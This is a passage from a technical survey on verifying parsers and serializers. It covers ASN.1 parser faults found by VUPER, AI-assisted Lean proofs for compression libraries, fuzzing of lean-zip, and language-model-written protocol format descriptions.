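- accepting a field that the sender wrote out although it has its default value

Comparing these parsers with one another could never have exposed these faults. The team checked this on five open-source parsers for messages between vehicles, where VUPER had found 14 kinds of fault. Comparing the five parsers with each other revealed 5 of the 14, and an existing tool that generates invalid messages revealed 2 of those 5. Only VUPER found the other nine. Because the experiment covered only faults that VUPER had already found, it cannot show whether the other methods catch anything that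 VUPER misses.

Testing the identities on each parser with its own serializer might have missed some of these faults too. The srsRAN and rasn serializers write extension groups that contain only absent fields, which the standard forbids, and their parsers accept them. If such a parser records the group as present but empty, the serializer writes the same bits again and the identity holds. The tester would then find the fault only by comparing the pair with a different serializer.

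### Crashing a phone through its own serializer

The team built four attacks on two open-source systems for mobile networks, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, in isolated test setups. Two of the attacks exploit violations of weak injection.

A 4G base station broadcasts a list of up to six carriers that it serves, but OpenAirInterface's phone software accepted a list of seven or more. The phone later reports its chosen carrier to the network as a number from 1 to 6. If it chose the seventh, the serializer cannot write the number and the program crashes. The other attack crashes a 5G base station during a handover, when one station passes a phone to another. A compromised station sends a message with a list that is too long, and the receiving station accepts it but crashes when serializing it for the phone. In both cases the parser returned a message that the serializer could not write, which weak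 injection forbids.

The other two attacks exploit the srsRAN fault with unknown extensions. In 5G, the phone can misread which of two keys protects its data, so its checks on incoming data fail and the connection ends. In 4G, it can misread the settings for a handover, including the choice of encryption, and lose contact with the new station.

Faults that allow a second encoding are usually less serious, but they can help an attacker identify a device. Of the parsers tested, only ProASN accepted an unknown extension whose stated length went beyond the end of the message. An attacker with a fake base station could send such a message and, if the phone replied, conclude that it has a Samsung modem.

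### When a real network breaks the standard

The team also ran VUPER on recorded traffic to check its interpretation of the standard. The recordings contained 186,398 messages between phones and the networks of operators in two countries. The other parsers accepted all of them. VUPER accepted all except 21% (3,906 of 18,499) of the 5G messages that one operator sent to phones.

Every rejected message included a field set to its default value. The standard requires senders to leave out such a field if its type is simple, so that each message has one encoding. By the standard, the operator's serializer is wrong to include the field, VUPER is right to reject the messages, and the other 11 parsers are wrong to accept them. But a phone that applied VUPER's rule would have discarded a fifth of the messages tested.

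The conflict concerns only which strings a parser accepts. A written-out default value has an obvious meaning, and VUPER and the other parsers returned the same result for every message that they all accepted. Only counting deviations from the standard would give tolerating a redundant default value the same weight as misreading an encryption key. It is more useful to score separately how a parser interprets valid messages, which valid messages it rejects, and which invalid ones it accepts. The first two scores should follow the standard. How much the third matters depends on whether a program hashes or compares the bytes, and on what other senders transmit.

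A grader can hold serializers to the standard even where parsers have to be more tolerant. The operator gains nothing from writing default values, and any strict receiver will reject a message that contains them.

The developers of asn1c fixed the missing range checks but similarly defended their parser's acceptance of extra encodings, citing the robustness principle. They then added an option to reject those encodings and left it off by default. Samsung acknowledged four of the faults in ProASN, including the acceptance of default values.

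### What the reference parser can miss

A reference parser has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be fast. VUPER, translated from Rocq into OCaml, took 0.17 seconds for 6,394 messages from base stations to phones, compared with 0.04 seconds for the C parser asn1c and 0.63 for the Python parser pycrate. That speed would be a disadvantage in a phone, but it was fast enough for millions of test inputs.

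The team names three ways in which VUPER can miss a fault. VUPER does not support some rarely used features of ASN.1, such as sets whose elements the sender must sort and fields so long that the sender must split them, so it cannot flag errors there. The fuzzer may never generate the input that triggers a fault. And the team may have misread the standard or forgotten one of its checks.

The VUPER paper considers a misreading unlikely because the round-trip properties leave little room for one. But the inverted pair in the small example format satisfied every round-trip property, so the proofs alone cannot support this confidence. The recorded traffic is better evidence, since VUPER returned the same results as other people's parsers on 182,492 real messages. That agreement covers only the features those messages use, and it cannot reveal a check that all the parsers leave out.

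VUPER deliberately omits the requirement that a message end where the input ends, because extra bits do not change the meaning of what came before. If a tested parser also ignores them, the comparison reveals no difference. A grader who uses such a reference for signed data therefore has to check for trailing bytes separately, or Bleichenbacher's forgery would pass.

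## What has been proved about parsers that AI systems wrote?

A language model that writes a parser can also write proofs about it, and a proof assistant can check those proofs without relying on the model. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, described one such project, lean-zip, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had an AI agent rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The original is written in C and is included in a great many programs.

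A compressor is a serializer whose messages are arbitrary byte strings, and a decompressor is the matching parser. The agent was Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, with no special training for proofs. De Moura does not give the version. He reports four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean program for the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method inside it.
2. The Lean program passed the C library's existing test suite.
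3. Claude proved theorems about the program.
4. Work began on a faster version, with proofs that it computes the same results as the readable one. This step was unfinished in February.

De Moura takes the second step as confirmation that the Lean and C programs behave the same, but a test suite can confirm this only for the inputs it tests. He also writes that the agent needed minimal human guidance. The fuzzing report on kirancodes.me says ten agents built lean-zip, but de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) give that number for Radix, a small verified programming language.

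Before lean-zip, Senjak (2018) formalized the DEFLATE standard in Coq, wrote a compression algorithm and proved that decompression reverses it, to the author's knowledge for the first time. That took a doctoral thesis, whereas a general-purpose AI model did most of the work in lean-zip.

### The main theorem, piece by piece

The theorem's name is `zlib_decompressSingle_compress`. Its first version consists of these pieces:

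| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `data : ByteArray` | the message, which can be any sequence of bytes |
| `level : UInt8` | the compression level, any whole number from 0 to 255 |
| `hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024` | an assumption, named hsize, that the message is shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes |
| `ZlibEncode.compress data level` | the compressor's output for this message and level |
| `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (…)` | the decompressor's result on that output |
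| `= .ok data` | this result is a success and contains exactly the original bytes |

The theorem states that p(s_ℓ(m)) = m for every level ℓ and every message m below the size limit, where s_ℓ is the compressor at level ℓ and p is the decompressor. This is the parse-after-serialize identity at each level. Users normally choose a level from 0 (uncompressed) to 9, but the theorem also covers the other 246 values. It requires the round trip to succeed, so a pair of functions that always fails would not satisfy it.

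The size limit comes from the way Claude wrote the proof. Lean accepts an ordinary recursive function only if it is certain to stop. A simple way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, called *fuel*, that drops by one at each step, and to make the function fail when the counter reaches zero. A theorem about such a function has to guarantee enough fuel, which Claude did by limiting the size of the data. De Moura expected a human engineer to remove the limit.

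By June 2026 the limit had become an extra argument to the decompressor, `maxOutputSize`, as a talk on Lean's website shows. The new theorem assumes `data.size ≤ maxOutputSize`. It covers messages of every length, because `maxOutputSize` can be chosen to be at least as large as the message.

An output limit is useful because a small compressed file can expand enough to fill the computer's memory. The revised theorem guarantees that the limit never blocks data that fits within it, but not that the decompressor stops at the limit. A decompressor that ignored `maxOutputSize` would also satisfy the theorem.

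### Streams from other compressors

A DEFLATE stream is a sequence of blocks. Each block either stores bytes directly or describes them with *literals*, which are single bytes, and *copies*, which repeat earlier output. The word "banana" can be six literals, or the literals b, a, n followed by the instruction "go back 2 bytes and copy 3". This copy overlaps its own output, because its third byte repeats the "a" it wrote first. The compressor writes these symbols with a Huffman code, which gives frequent symbols shorter bit strings. It can use a fixed code from the standard or put its own code into the block.

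The same data has many valid DEFLATE encodings, and two compressors usually produce different ones, so the serialize-after-parse identity fails. The parse-after-serialize identity holds for lean-zip, but it covers at most 256 streams for each message, one per compression level.

If a compressor never wrote overlapping copies, a decompressor that handled them wrongly would still satisfy the main theorem, but it would garble the "banana" stream above when another program sent it. Like any round-trip property, the theorem also would not rule out a mistake that both functions share, such as a checksum with its bytes in the wrong order.

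De Moura argues that when code and its tests share a wrong assumption, the tests miss it but attempting a proof exposes it, because the assumption becomes a statement that nobody can prove. That works only if the theorem refers to something independent of the code, which a round-trip theorem does not.

The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with invalid streams, such as one whose first copy reaches back before the start of the output. The change log for the C library zlib, in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a bug where a decompression function failed to detect copies from too far back and put uninitialized memory into its output.

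### A second decoder as the format description

To cover streams from other compressors, lean-zip needs a theorem that connects its decompressor with a formal description of DEFLATE. The project's proof instructions, *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, indicate that it has one. They tell AI agents how to prove round trips, using theorems about DEFLATE as examples. The listing *lean-roundtrip-proofs* lists kim-em as their author, the account that publishes lean-zip.

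The file describes two decoders. One, `inflate`, works on bytes and is the one a program would run. The other works on a list of single bits and is written for proofs. It reads one bit that indicates whether the block is the last and two that give the block's type, then decodes the block. It is a formal description of the format, since it determines which bit strings encode which data.

The proof for each compression method has four stages:

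- *The compressor's output.* In bits, the output equals some content followed by fewer than 8 bits of padding. If the content has 61 bits, for example, the compressor adds three zeros to complete the last byte.
- *Extra bits at the end.* Bits added after the input do not change what the bit decoder reads, which is Vest's prefix security for bits instead of bytes. The proof starts with reading a few bits and builds up through symbols, code tables and blocks.
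- *The bits left over.* A variant of the bit decoder returns the unread bits along with the data. The proofs show that it returns the same data as the original and leaves exactly the padding. The zlib and gzip formats need this because they put a checksum after the compressed data, so a program has to know where the data ends.
- *From bits to bytes.* A theorem named `inflate_complete` carries the result over to `inflate`.

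The proof for all levels then has four cases: stored data, the fixed code, a method that delays a copy to look for a better one, and codes built for the data.

The file describes the purpose of `inflate_complete` but does not include its statement. Its name and its place in the chain suggest that whenever the bit decoder turns a stream into data, `inflate` returns the same data, perhaps only up to a size limit. If so, lean-zip's decompressor is correct on valid streams from any compressor, to the extent that the bit decoder matches the standard. The chain does not need the converse, so it provides no evidence that `inflate` rejects every stream the bit decoder rejects.

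According to a post on kirancodes.me, lean-zip's proofs cover DEFLATE, Huffman codes and a checksum as well as the round trip, and the package contains specifications that the post's author removed before testing.

A person still has to compare the bit decoder with the English standard. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, by a programmer who wrote a decompressor from the standards document alone, describes cases that the document leaves open. Anyone who writes a formal description has to decide how to handle them, and a round trip with one's own compressor won't settle the question, because the compressor doesn't need to produce such streams.

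The instruction file also qualifies the description "minimal guidance". It prescribes the form and order of the lemmas and warns about two rewriting rules that make Lean's simplifier loop forever. Agents may have written these notes as they worked, but any later agent starts with a worked-out strategy for this kind of proof.

### Which code has the proof

The theorem covers only two Lean functions in the lean-zip package, and not the C library. The package's front page, *lean-zip*, describes it as bindings to the C libraries for zlib and Zstandard, with support for tar and ZIP archives, and does not mention the proofs. Its first example calls `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem covers `ZlibEncode.compress`, so a programmer who wants the proved code has to check which function a program calls.

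The page also lists known weaknesses that a theorem about byte strings could not rule out. Archive extraction creates a directory and then writes files into it, and between these steps another user of the same machine could replace the directory with a link to somewhere else. Lean's standard library lacks the operating-system calls that would prevent this.

### Over 100 million test runs

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip and published the results on kirancodes.me. Before having an AI agent, also Claude, search for bugs, Gopinathan removed the theorems, documentation and C bindings so that the agent would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early.

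The agent's main tool was AFL++, a fuzzer that saves inputs that reach new parts of a program and modifies them to create more inputs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, starting from 359 sample files. The fuzzers covered six entry points: ZIP extraction, gzip decompression, raw DEFLATE decompression, tar extraction, compressed tar files and compression. The agent also built versions of the program that report memory errors and undefined behavior at runtime, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitate known attacks on zlib.

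After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had four crashing inputs, which led to two bugs.

The more serious bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To make room for an array of n bytes, the runtime computes 24 + n modulo 2⁶⁴, where the 24 bytes hold information about the array. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then reads from the file as if there were room for n bytes and overwrites the memory after the reserved space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 triggers the bug, as does a five-line Lean program unrelated to lean-zip. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published.

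The other bug was in `Archive.lean`, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which contains no theorems. It reads the compressed size from the archive and tries to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a stated compressed size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop. The common unzip program checks the size first.

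Both crashes of the ZIP reader happened because `Archive.lean` did not reject sizes larger than the file. With that check, the archive with the enormous number would never have reached the faulty code in the runtime. Heartbleed also came from a program that used a length supplied by an attacker without checking it. A ZIP parser built from EverParse's combinators would contain this check, because a length-prefixed parser fails if its input is shorter than the stated length.

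The agent found no out-of-bounds array reads or writes, use of freed memory, undefined behavior or other memory errors in the compression and decompression code itself.

### Were these bugs in the verified program?

In "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", Gopinathan describes the stripped package as purely verified code, but then explains that the archive reader never had a proof.

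The main objection to the title is that the bugs are in code the proofs did not cover, so they are not bugs in the verified program. No theorem turned out to be false. The faulty runtime is also separate from Lean's kernel, so the discovery does not show that Lean accepts false proofs. The theorem about compression will still hold once the developers repair the runtime and add a size check to the archive reader.

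The case for the title rests partly on the point of view of the person who runs the program. An attacker who takes over a computer through a ZIP file doesn't care which component had the flaw, and a user cannot install the proved functions without a runtime. Publicity for lean-zip also claimed more than the theorem established. The talk on Lean's website summarizes the project by saying that the AI "proved the code correct", which most readers would take to mean more than a round-trip theorem about two functions.

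Gopinathan's conclusion is close to the objection. Gopinathan calls the absence of memory errors the remarkable result and says both bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

But the fuzzing reveals little about the proofs. Lean discards proofs when it compiles a program, so the tested program would have run the same way without the round-trip proof. In any ordinary program, Lean prevents most of the errors the tools looked for, because an array access needs either a proof or a run-time check that the position exists. Claude, which did not know about the theorems, credited Lean's type system and its rules for recursion.

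These tools also would not detect a decompressor that returned wrong data without crashing. Differential testing against the C library could, but the post reports no such testing.

Lean's rules prevent memory errors like those found in the C library. According to the library's change log, a function in versions 1.2.8 to 1.3.2 could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. The log credits Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, with finding a different bug, in which uninitialized memory reached a gzip file.

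### A Zstandard decoding table

In a smaller project in July 2026, Adam Langley, who writes the blog ImperialViolet, wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format that often replaces gzip. He asked language models to prove facts about the most intricate part.

Like DEFLATE, Zstandard describes data as literals and copies. It encodes most of the numbers in the copy instructions with a method called FSE (finite state entropy). An FSE decoder is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state stands for a symbol. A table gives the number of bits to read in that state and a baseline, and the decoder adds the bits to the baseline to get its next state. In Langley's example with 16 states, five states stand for the symbol B:

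| State | Bits to read | Baseline | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 |

A symbol with probability 5/16 ideally takes about 1.68 bits. A Huffman code must use a whole number of bits for each symbol, but here B sometimes takes one bit and sometimes two, which averages almost the ideal.

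The file contains only the symbols' probabilities, and the decoder builds the table from them. The theorem assumes that the table-building function succeeds, and then establishes four facts:

1. The table has 2ᵏ entries, where k is the accuracy given in the file. In the example k is 4.
2. Each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for, such as five for B.
3. The baseline plus any value of the bits is always a valid state. In state 8, the largest result is 12 + 3 = 15.
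4. For every symbol that occurs and every next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

A fast decoder relies on the third fact to look up the next state without checking that it exists. The fourth matters to a compressor, which works backwards from the last symbol. Once it has chosen a state for a symbol, the table determines the state for the symbol before it. A proof that decompression reverses compression would need this fact, but Langley wrote no compressor, so his project has no round-trip theorem.

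A wrong table could also satisfy these four facts. All four would remain true if the function swapped the entries for states 2 and 5, but a decoder in state 2 that read the bits 00 would then move to state 8 instead of the standard's state 4, and it would misread real files. Langley's tests against the standard's three sample tables would catch such a mistake only if it affected those samples.

Langley wrote the table-building function, and the models proved the theorem. Several did so without help in about 20 minutes, each using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of his code in a less imperative style, because Lean's proof tools handle loops and mutable variables less well. Langley then checked that Lean accepted the proofs and that they had no gaps. For comparison, he recalls that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten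 times as long on proofs as on design and implementation.

A proof can also replace a runtime check. One kind of Zstandard block contains a single byte to repeat, which the decoder has to read. In C, trying to read that byte from an empty block would be a memory error. Lean requires a proof that the block is not empty, and Langley's program provides it with a one-line theorem that blocks of this kind have a content size of 1.

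The finished decoder runs ten times slower than the standard zstd program. Langley and his models tried to speed up such code with assembly language, using a tool from Amazon Web Services to prove that the assembly matched the Lean functions. This worked for tiny functions, but they could not make it work for larger ones. He did not publish the decoder, so outsiders cannot check its theorem.

*lean-zstd*, which split off from lean-zip, is an open counterpart to Morrison's project. It contains a Zstandard decompressor in Lean, with formal specifications and correctness proofs. The decompressor covers all the main steps, from reading the file's structure to carrying out the copies. The project's description lists a compressor only through bindings to C, so the specification can't be a round trip between two Lean functions.

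### Smaller theorems and larger projects

Some recent proofs about code that reads untrusted data rule out memory errors but don't cover the format, so a decoder can satisfy them and still misread every file. According to de Moura's slides, Jonathan Protzenko of Google used automatic proof tactics in Lean to prove that an unchecked array access in jxl-rs, an image decoder written in Rust, always stays within bounds. A group at Google that works on zerocopy, a library for reading Rust values directly from bytes, is also building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers and AI agents write Lean specifications inside Rust code that bypasses the compiler's safety checks. The talk on Lean's website reports that Google's agent system Antigravity has written such code and proved it sound.

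CBCL, O'Connor's message language, is another case of AI-assisted proofs in Lean, but its general round-trip theorem covers only plain symbols.

These projects can't be used to estimate a success rate, because each is a single case that its authors chose to report. De Moura doesn't give the time, cost or number of failed attempts for lean-zip. Estimating a rate requires many tasks and a record of the failures, as in VerusEval. But VerusEval consists of general programming tasks, so its rates may not apply to parsers, whose theorems are easy to state but may need long proofs.

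Langley suspects that proof effort may grow too fast in larger systems, even for current models. In a project outside parsing, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify in Lean the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share references to data. The 39,000-line result took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models repaired proofs, applied known patterns to new cases and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, including one for function calls that took two days.

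## Can an AI system write the format description itself?

The proofs about lean-zip's decompressor depend on a bit decoder that restates the DEFLATE standard in Lean. Any proof of conformity needs a formal description of this kind, and many formats have none. For example, RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, explain message layouts in English and diagrams. *Synthesizing Precise Protocol Specs from Natural Language for Effective Test Generation* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20% of RFCs include a grammar, so most apparently do not.

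Writing a description by hand takes from minutes to months. In *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025), Zheng, Xie and colleagues timed two experts who wrote descriptions from RFCs. The experts needed half an hour for IPv4 (16 lines) and six hours for BGP-4, which networks use to exchange routes (164 lines). In the talk *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, Ramananandro, one of EverParse's developers, estimates about one person-year for the network part of Hyper-V.

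A language model could write the format description much faster, but any mistakes in the description carry over to the generated parser. EverParse proves the same theorems about a parser whether or not the description matches the standard. A grader who lets a model write the description therefore needs a way to find mistakes in it.

### From an RFC to a 3D description

*3DGen* presents an early system from Microsoft Research in which a language model, GPT-4, writes descriptions in EverParse's 3D language. It works in a loop:

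1. Three agents share the drafting. One has the RFC and explains the format, one has the 2,000-line manual for 3D and writes the description, and one plans the work and runs the tools.
2. The 3D compiler checks the draft and returns any syntax or type errors to the agents.
3. A test generator translates the description into formulas for the solver Z3 and asks it for strings that the description accepts and strings that it rejects.
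4. An existing program labels each string as valid or invalid. The team used Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic.
5. EverParse compiles the draft, and the system runs the result on the labeled strings. The agents receive the failures and revise the draft, up to 15 times per attempt.

Suppose a description requires a byte above 42, followed by one byte of any value. Z3 can supply 2B 00, which the description accepts, and 2A 00, which it rejects because hexadecimal 2A is 42. Z3 can also compare two descriptions. If another draft also allows 42 as the first byte, Z3 returns 2A 00 as a string that only the second draft accepts. If Z3 proves that no string is accepted by one draft and rejected by the other, the two drafts accept exactly the same inputs of every length.

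The team made five attempts at each of 20 internet formats. For nine formats, at least one attempt agreed with all of Wireshark's labels. For the other eleven, the team concluded that the labels were at fault. Wireshark is a diagnostic tool and accepts many packets that the RFCs forbid. The RFC for the tunneling protocol GRE requires the version number to be zero, but Wireshark accepts other numbers, probably because a variant of GRE uses version 1. For IPv6, Wireshark instead rejects packets that the RFC allows, because it also checks the packet inside the IPv6 packet.

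Two of the researchers then corrected the labels by hand, guided by the RFCs. With these labels, and new runs where necessary, the system produced at least one passing description for each of the 20 formats. The higher figure therefore reflects the work of two experts as well as GPT-4, and some of their corrections required judgment. For example, the RFC for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 of the protocol but has no firm rule that the version field must equal 2. The agents consistently wrote such a rule, and the researchers changed the labels to match.

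### Descriptions that pass the same tests

For eight formats, several attempts passed the tests. For seven of these, at least two passing descriptions accepted different packets. One description of ARP, the protocol that finds the hardware address for an IP address, ended with an invented field that took up any remaining bytes. It passed because no test marked a packet with extra bytes as invalid.

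The team suggests that a user could always choose the stricter candidate, which was the correct one for ARP and IPv4. This rule would fail whenever a model adds an incorrect restriction that no test violates.

EverParse's developers had already written descriptions of seven of the formats by hand, so the team could compare them:

| Format | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| IPv6, Ethernet | both descriptions accept the same packets |
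| UDP | the handwritten description lacked a check on the length |
| ICMP, VXLAN | a field in the handwritten description was too short |
| IPv4 | the generated description lacked checks on lengths and options |
| TCP | the generated description lacked checks on options |

The three faulty handwritten descriptions accepted the same packets as the generated ones after the team repaired them. For IPv4, the system found the missing checks when the team gave it tests derived from the handwritten description. That fix works only if someone already has a correct description.

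EverParse proved the same properties for every description it accepted, whether or not the description was correct. Even the parser for the faulty ARP description is non-malleable, because the invented field records the extra bytes in the message.

### What acceptance tests miss

These comparisons cover which packets a description accepts, not what the packets mean. A TCP sender can state the largest segment it will accept in a four-byte option, with one byte for the kind, one for the length, and two for the size, high byte first. The option 02 04 05 B4 means 1,460 bytes, but a description that reads the size low byte first gives 46,085. If neither description restricts the size, both accept exactly the same strings, so neither Z3 nor Wireshark's labels can distinguish them. The 3DGen team mentions that a person could easily make this mistake.

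A wrong order of fields also goes undetected unless the fields have different constraints. In VXLAN, another tunneling protocol, the agents first put a flag and some reserved bits in the wrong order because the RFC's text describes the flag first and only its diagram shows the right order. The description required the flag to be 1, so a real packet failed and exposed the mistake. If a model swapped the two ports of a UDP packet, real packets would not expose the mistake in this way.

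### Testing parsers against a description from an RFC

Zheng and colleagues' ParCleanse uses a format description written by a language model to find faults in existing parsers. To handle long documents, it splits an RFC into sections and has GPT-4o describe each one separately. The model then identifies which sections give details of others and combines their descriptions from the bottom up. EverParse checks the descriptions' syntax.

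ParCleanse next produces a valid packet for each variant of a message, then changes the packet to violate one rule at a time. In the routing protocol Babel, for example, a router's identifier must not be all zeros or all ones. ParCleanse sent one packet with identifier 1 and another with identifier 0. The parser in FRRouting, a widely used collection of routing software, accepted both. Another Babel program lacked the same check, so comparing the two would not have revealed the fault.

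A disagreement can also mean that the description is wrong. ParCleanse records which section each rule came from, so it can show the model that section and ask whether the parser or the description is wrong. If it is the description, the model corrects it.

The researchers tested nine protocols, with parsers in C, Go and Python, and compared the extracted descriptions with the two experts' descriptions. In the table below, precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of the experts' items that the model found.

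| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Message types | 100% | 100% |
| Field names | 99% | 95% |
| Field types | 94% | 91% |
| Rules about a single field | 98% | 82% |
| Rules that relate several fields | 73% | 44% |

The last row covers only 25 rules, and the model found 11 of them. RFCs often leave such rules implicit. TCP's standard, for instance, specifies that padding makes the header end on a 32-bit boundary but not how to calculate the padding.

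The tests produced 90 disagreements. The model classified 79 as parser errors, 76 of them correctly, and the other 11 as errors in its own description, all correctly. The parser errors came from 69 distinct bugs, 36 of which developers had confirmed. In the three C parsers, all from FRRouting, ParCleanse found 33 bugs, while ParDiff, a tool that compares implementations with each other, found 4.

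The model recognized its own mistakes only when the researchers gave it the right section of the RFC. When they gave it the whole RFC instead, it identified none of the 11 errors in the description. A grader who relied on that description would have marked correct parsers as faulty.

ParCleanse can also miss a rule that is absent from both the description and the parser, because the two then agree and no test fails.

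### Comparing a description of the code with a description of the RFC

*Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers*, from the same group, presents ParVal, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two 3D descriptions, one from the parser's source code and one from the RFC. A person then compares the two in about 20 minutes.

To describe the code, the model first collects the parsing logic from different files into a single function that returns true or false. It then tests its description against this function and revises the description until the two agree. The RFC's description is not checked this way.

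The researchers tried ParVal on one protocol, BFD, which routers use to detect failed connections quickly. The description of the code was correct, and the description of the RFC was correct in nearly all its fields but contained only 58.3% of the experts' constraints. ParCleanse found all the single-field rules in the same RFC, but its figures are for a format description that the model had already corrected after testing against a parser.

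The comparison found 36 differences. Two came from extraction mistakes, which gives the reported false positive rate of 5.6%. Another 32 came from seven bugs in the code, five of them new. The sample is one protocol, so the low rate may not hold for others.

The last two differences arose because the code required a packet length of at least 24 and a nonzero Detect Mult field. RFC 5880 contains both rules in its instructions for receiving packets, so the model had missed them. The researchers instead attributed the differences to gaps in the RFC, reporting that it did not state either rule explicitly. Counting these two differences as extraction mistakes would double the false positive rate to 11%.

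### Have newer models changed this?

The figures above come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and some of their difficulties were practical. GPT-4 could not take in the longest RFCs, so the 3DGen team shortened them by hand, and the model often made mistakes in 3D's unfamiliar syntax. Newer models probably have much less trouble with both, but they still cannot learn from an RFC what it leaves out.

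*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, gives the clearest evidence of progress on proofs. It includes a Lean version of parts of Vest with 42 specifications to prove. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 proved all 42. One theorem, about Bitcoin's variable-length integers, took six lines, although the case analysis is in helper theorems. The benchmark supplied these specifications, so the result shows that models can prove a parser correct when given the specification.

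For text formats, *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) presents Autogrammar, which writes grammars for small special-purpose languages from their official documentation and data about which inputs run. For comparison, the researchers ran Arvada, an algorithm that learns from examples and can use a program to check whether a string is valid. After an average of 63,000 checks and 14.6 hours, Arvada's grammar still rejected 97.5% of unseen valid queries. The paper calls Autogrammar's result near-perfect. However, the score it reports for Arvada only measures how many valid queries the grammar accepts, so a grammar could score well while also accepting invalid ones.

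Other researchers use language models to formalize the order of a protocol's messages, which is harder to check with single packets. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracts formal models from RFCs and revises them with feedback from a language model. *RFCLLM* (2026) warns that much work on network security and testing assumes that language models understand specifications perfectly, and proposes to measure whether they do. These projects use different formats and measures, so their results cannot be combined with those of 3DGen and ParCleanse to estimate a rate of improvement.

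### An unambiguous description of the wrong format

An ambiguity check doesn't require a standard, test packets or another parser. If a model omits the tag of a union or writes two overlapping alternatives, a tool such as EverCDDL or RecordFlux can report the conflict, and the model can fix the description as it would fix a syntax error. This removes some wrong descriptions with very little work.

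But many mistakes leave a description unambiguous. The length byte in the TCP option 02 04 05 B4 counts all four bytes of the option. If a model takes it to count only the data that follows, the resulting parser will expect two more bytes and take them from the next option. The mistaken rule still gives every string at most one meaning, and a tool can derive a parser and serializer from it that satisfy both round-trip identities. The faults that the 3DGen team found in passing descriptions, such as the invented field and the missing checks, don't cause ambiguity either.

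### Where independent evidence can come from

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the user's intention exists only in the user's head. Descriptions of public formats are easier to check than specifications of most programs, because standards, traffic and other people's software all provide evidence of what the format is meant to be. A grader can compare a description with each of them.

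| Evidence | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published test vectors | wrong byte order, swapped fields | mistakes in cases without a vector |
| Captured traffic | rules that are too strict | rules that are too lenient |
| Other implementations | wrong decisions on any input a tester can generate | mistakes that all of them share |
| Human review | missing or misread rules | mistakes the reviewer also makes |

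*Test vectors* are strings published together with their meanings. A single vector that pairs 02 04 05 B4 with the number 1,460 exposes a description that uses the wrong byte order, which no number of valid/invalid labels can do. However, standards usually contain few test vectors, and a model may have seen them in training and written a description that fits them but misses the general rule.

Captured traffic shows what real programs send. It can reveal a restriction that a model invented, because a genuine packet will violate it. But a description that accepted every string would also accept all the captured traffic, so tests need invalid inputs too. Some senders also break the standard, as the operator in VUPER's recordings did by writing out default values.

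Another implementation can be used to check any input, including invalid ones, and most implementations also return the parsed message. The tester should compare these messages as well as whether each input is accepted, as the VUPER team did where it could. The main weakness is that programmers copy each other's tolerance and mistakes. Wireshark's labels were too lenient in most of the disputed formats, and both Babel programs lacked the same check. The 3DGen team warns against using an AI system to blindly match an old program's behavior.

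A human reviewer can compare the description with the standard because descriptions are short. The handwritten 3D description of TCP has 161 lines, while the C code that EverParse generates from it has 1,445. Experts still overlook errors, and three of EverParse's seven handwritten descriptions contained them. Lahiri gives a similar example from general programming. Reviewers had rated a specification for the common elements of two lists as strong, but an empty output list always satisfied it.

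Reviewers may do better when asked specific questions. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. For format descriptions, Z3 can find a packet that one candidate accepts and another rejects. For ARP, the reviewer would only have to decide whether anything may follow the last field. This method won't expose a misreading that all the candidates share.

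### When one model writes both the description and the parser

If the same model writes the description and the parser, it can make the same mistake in both. With the misread TCP length, the proof of conformity would succeed because the parser matches the wrong description. As with the inverted parser and serializer in the small example format, agreement between the description and the parser doesn't show that either follows the standard.

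A model that sees the code has an easy way to produce such agreement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had three models write specifications for 500 correct programs. An automatic verifier then tried to prove that each program met its specification:

| What the model received | Specifications that the verifier proved |
|---|---|
| Code only | 22.73% |
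| Requirement and code | 18.47% |
| Requirement and function signature | 9.27% |

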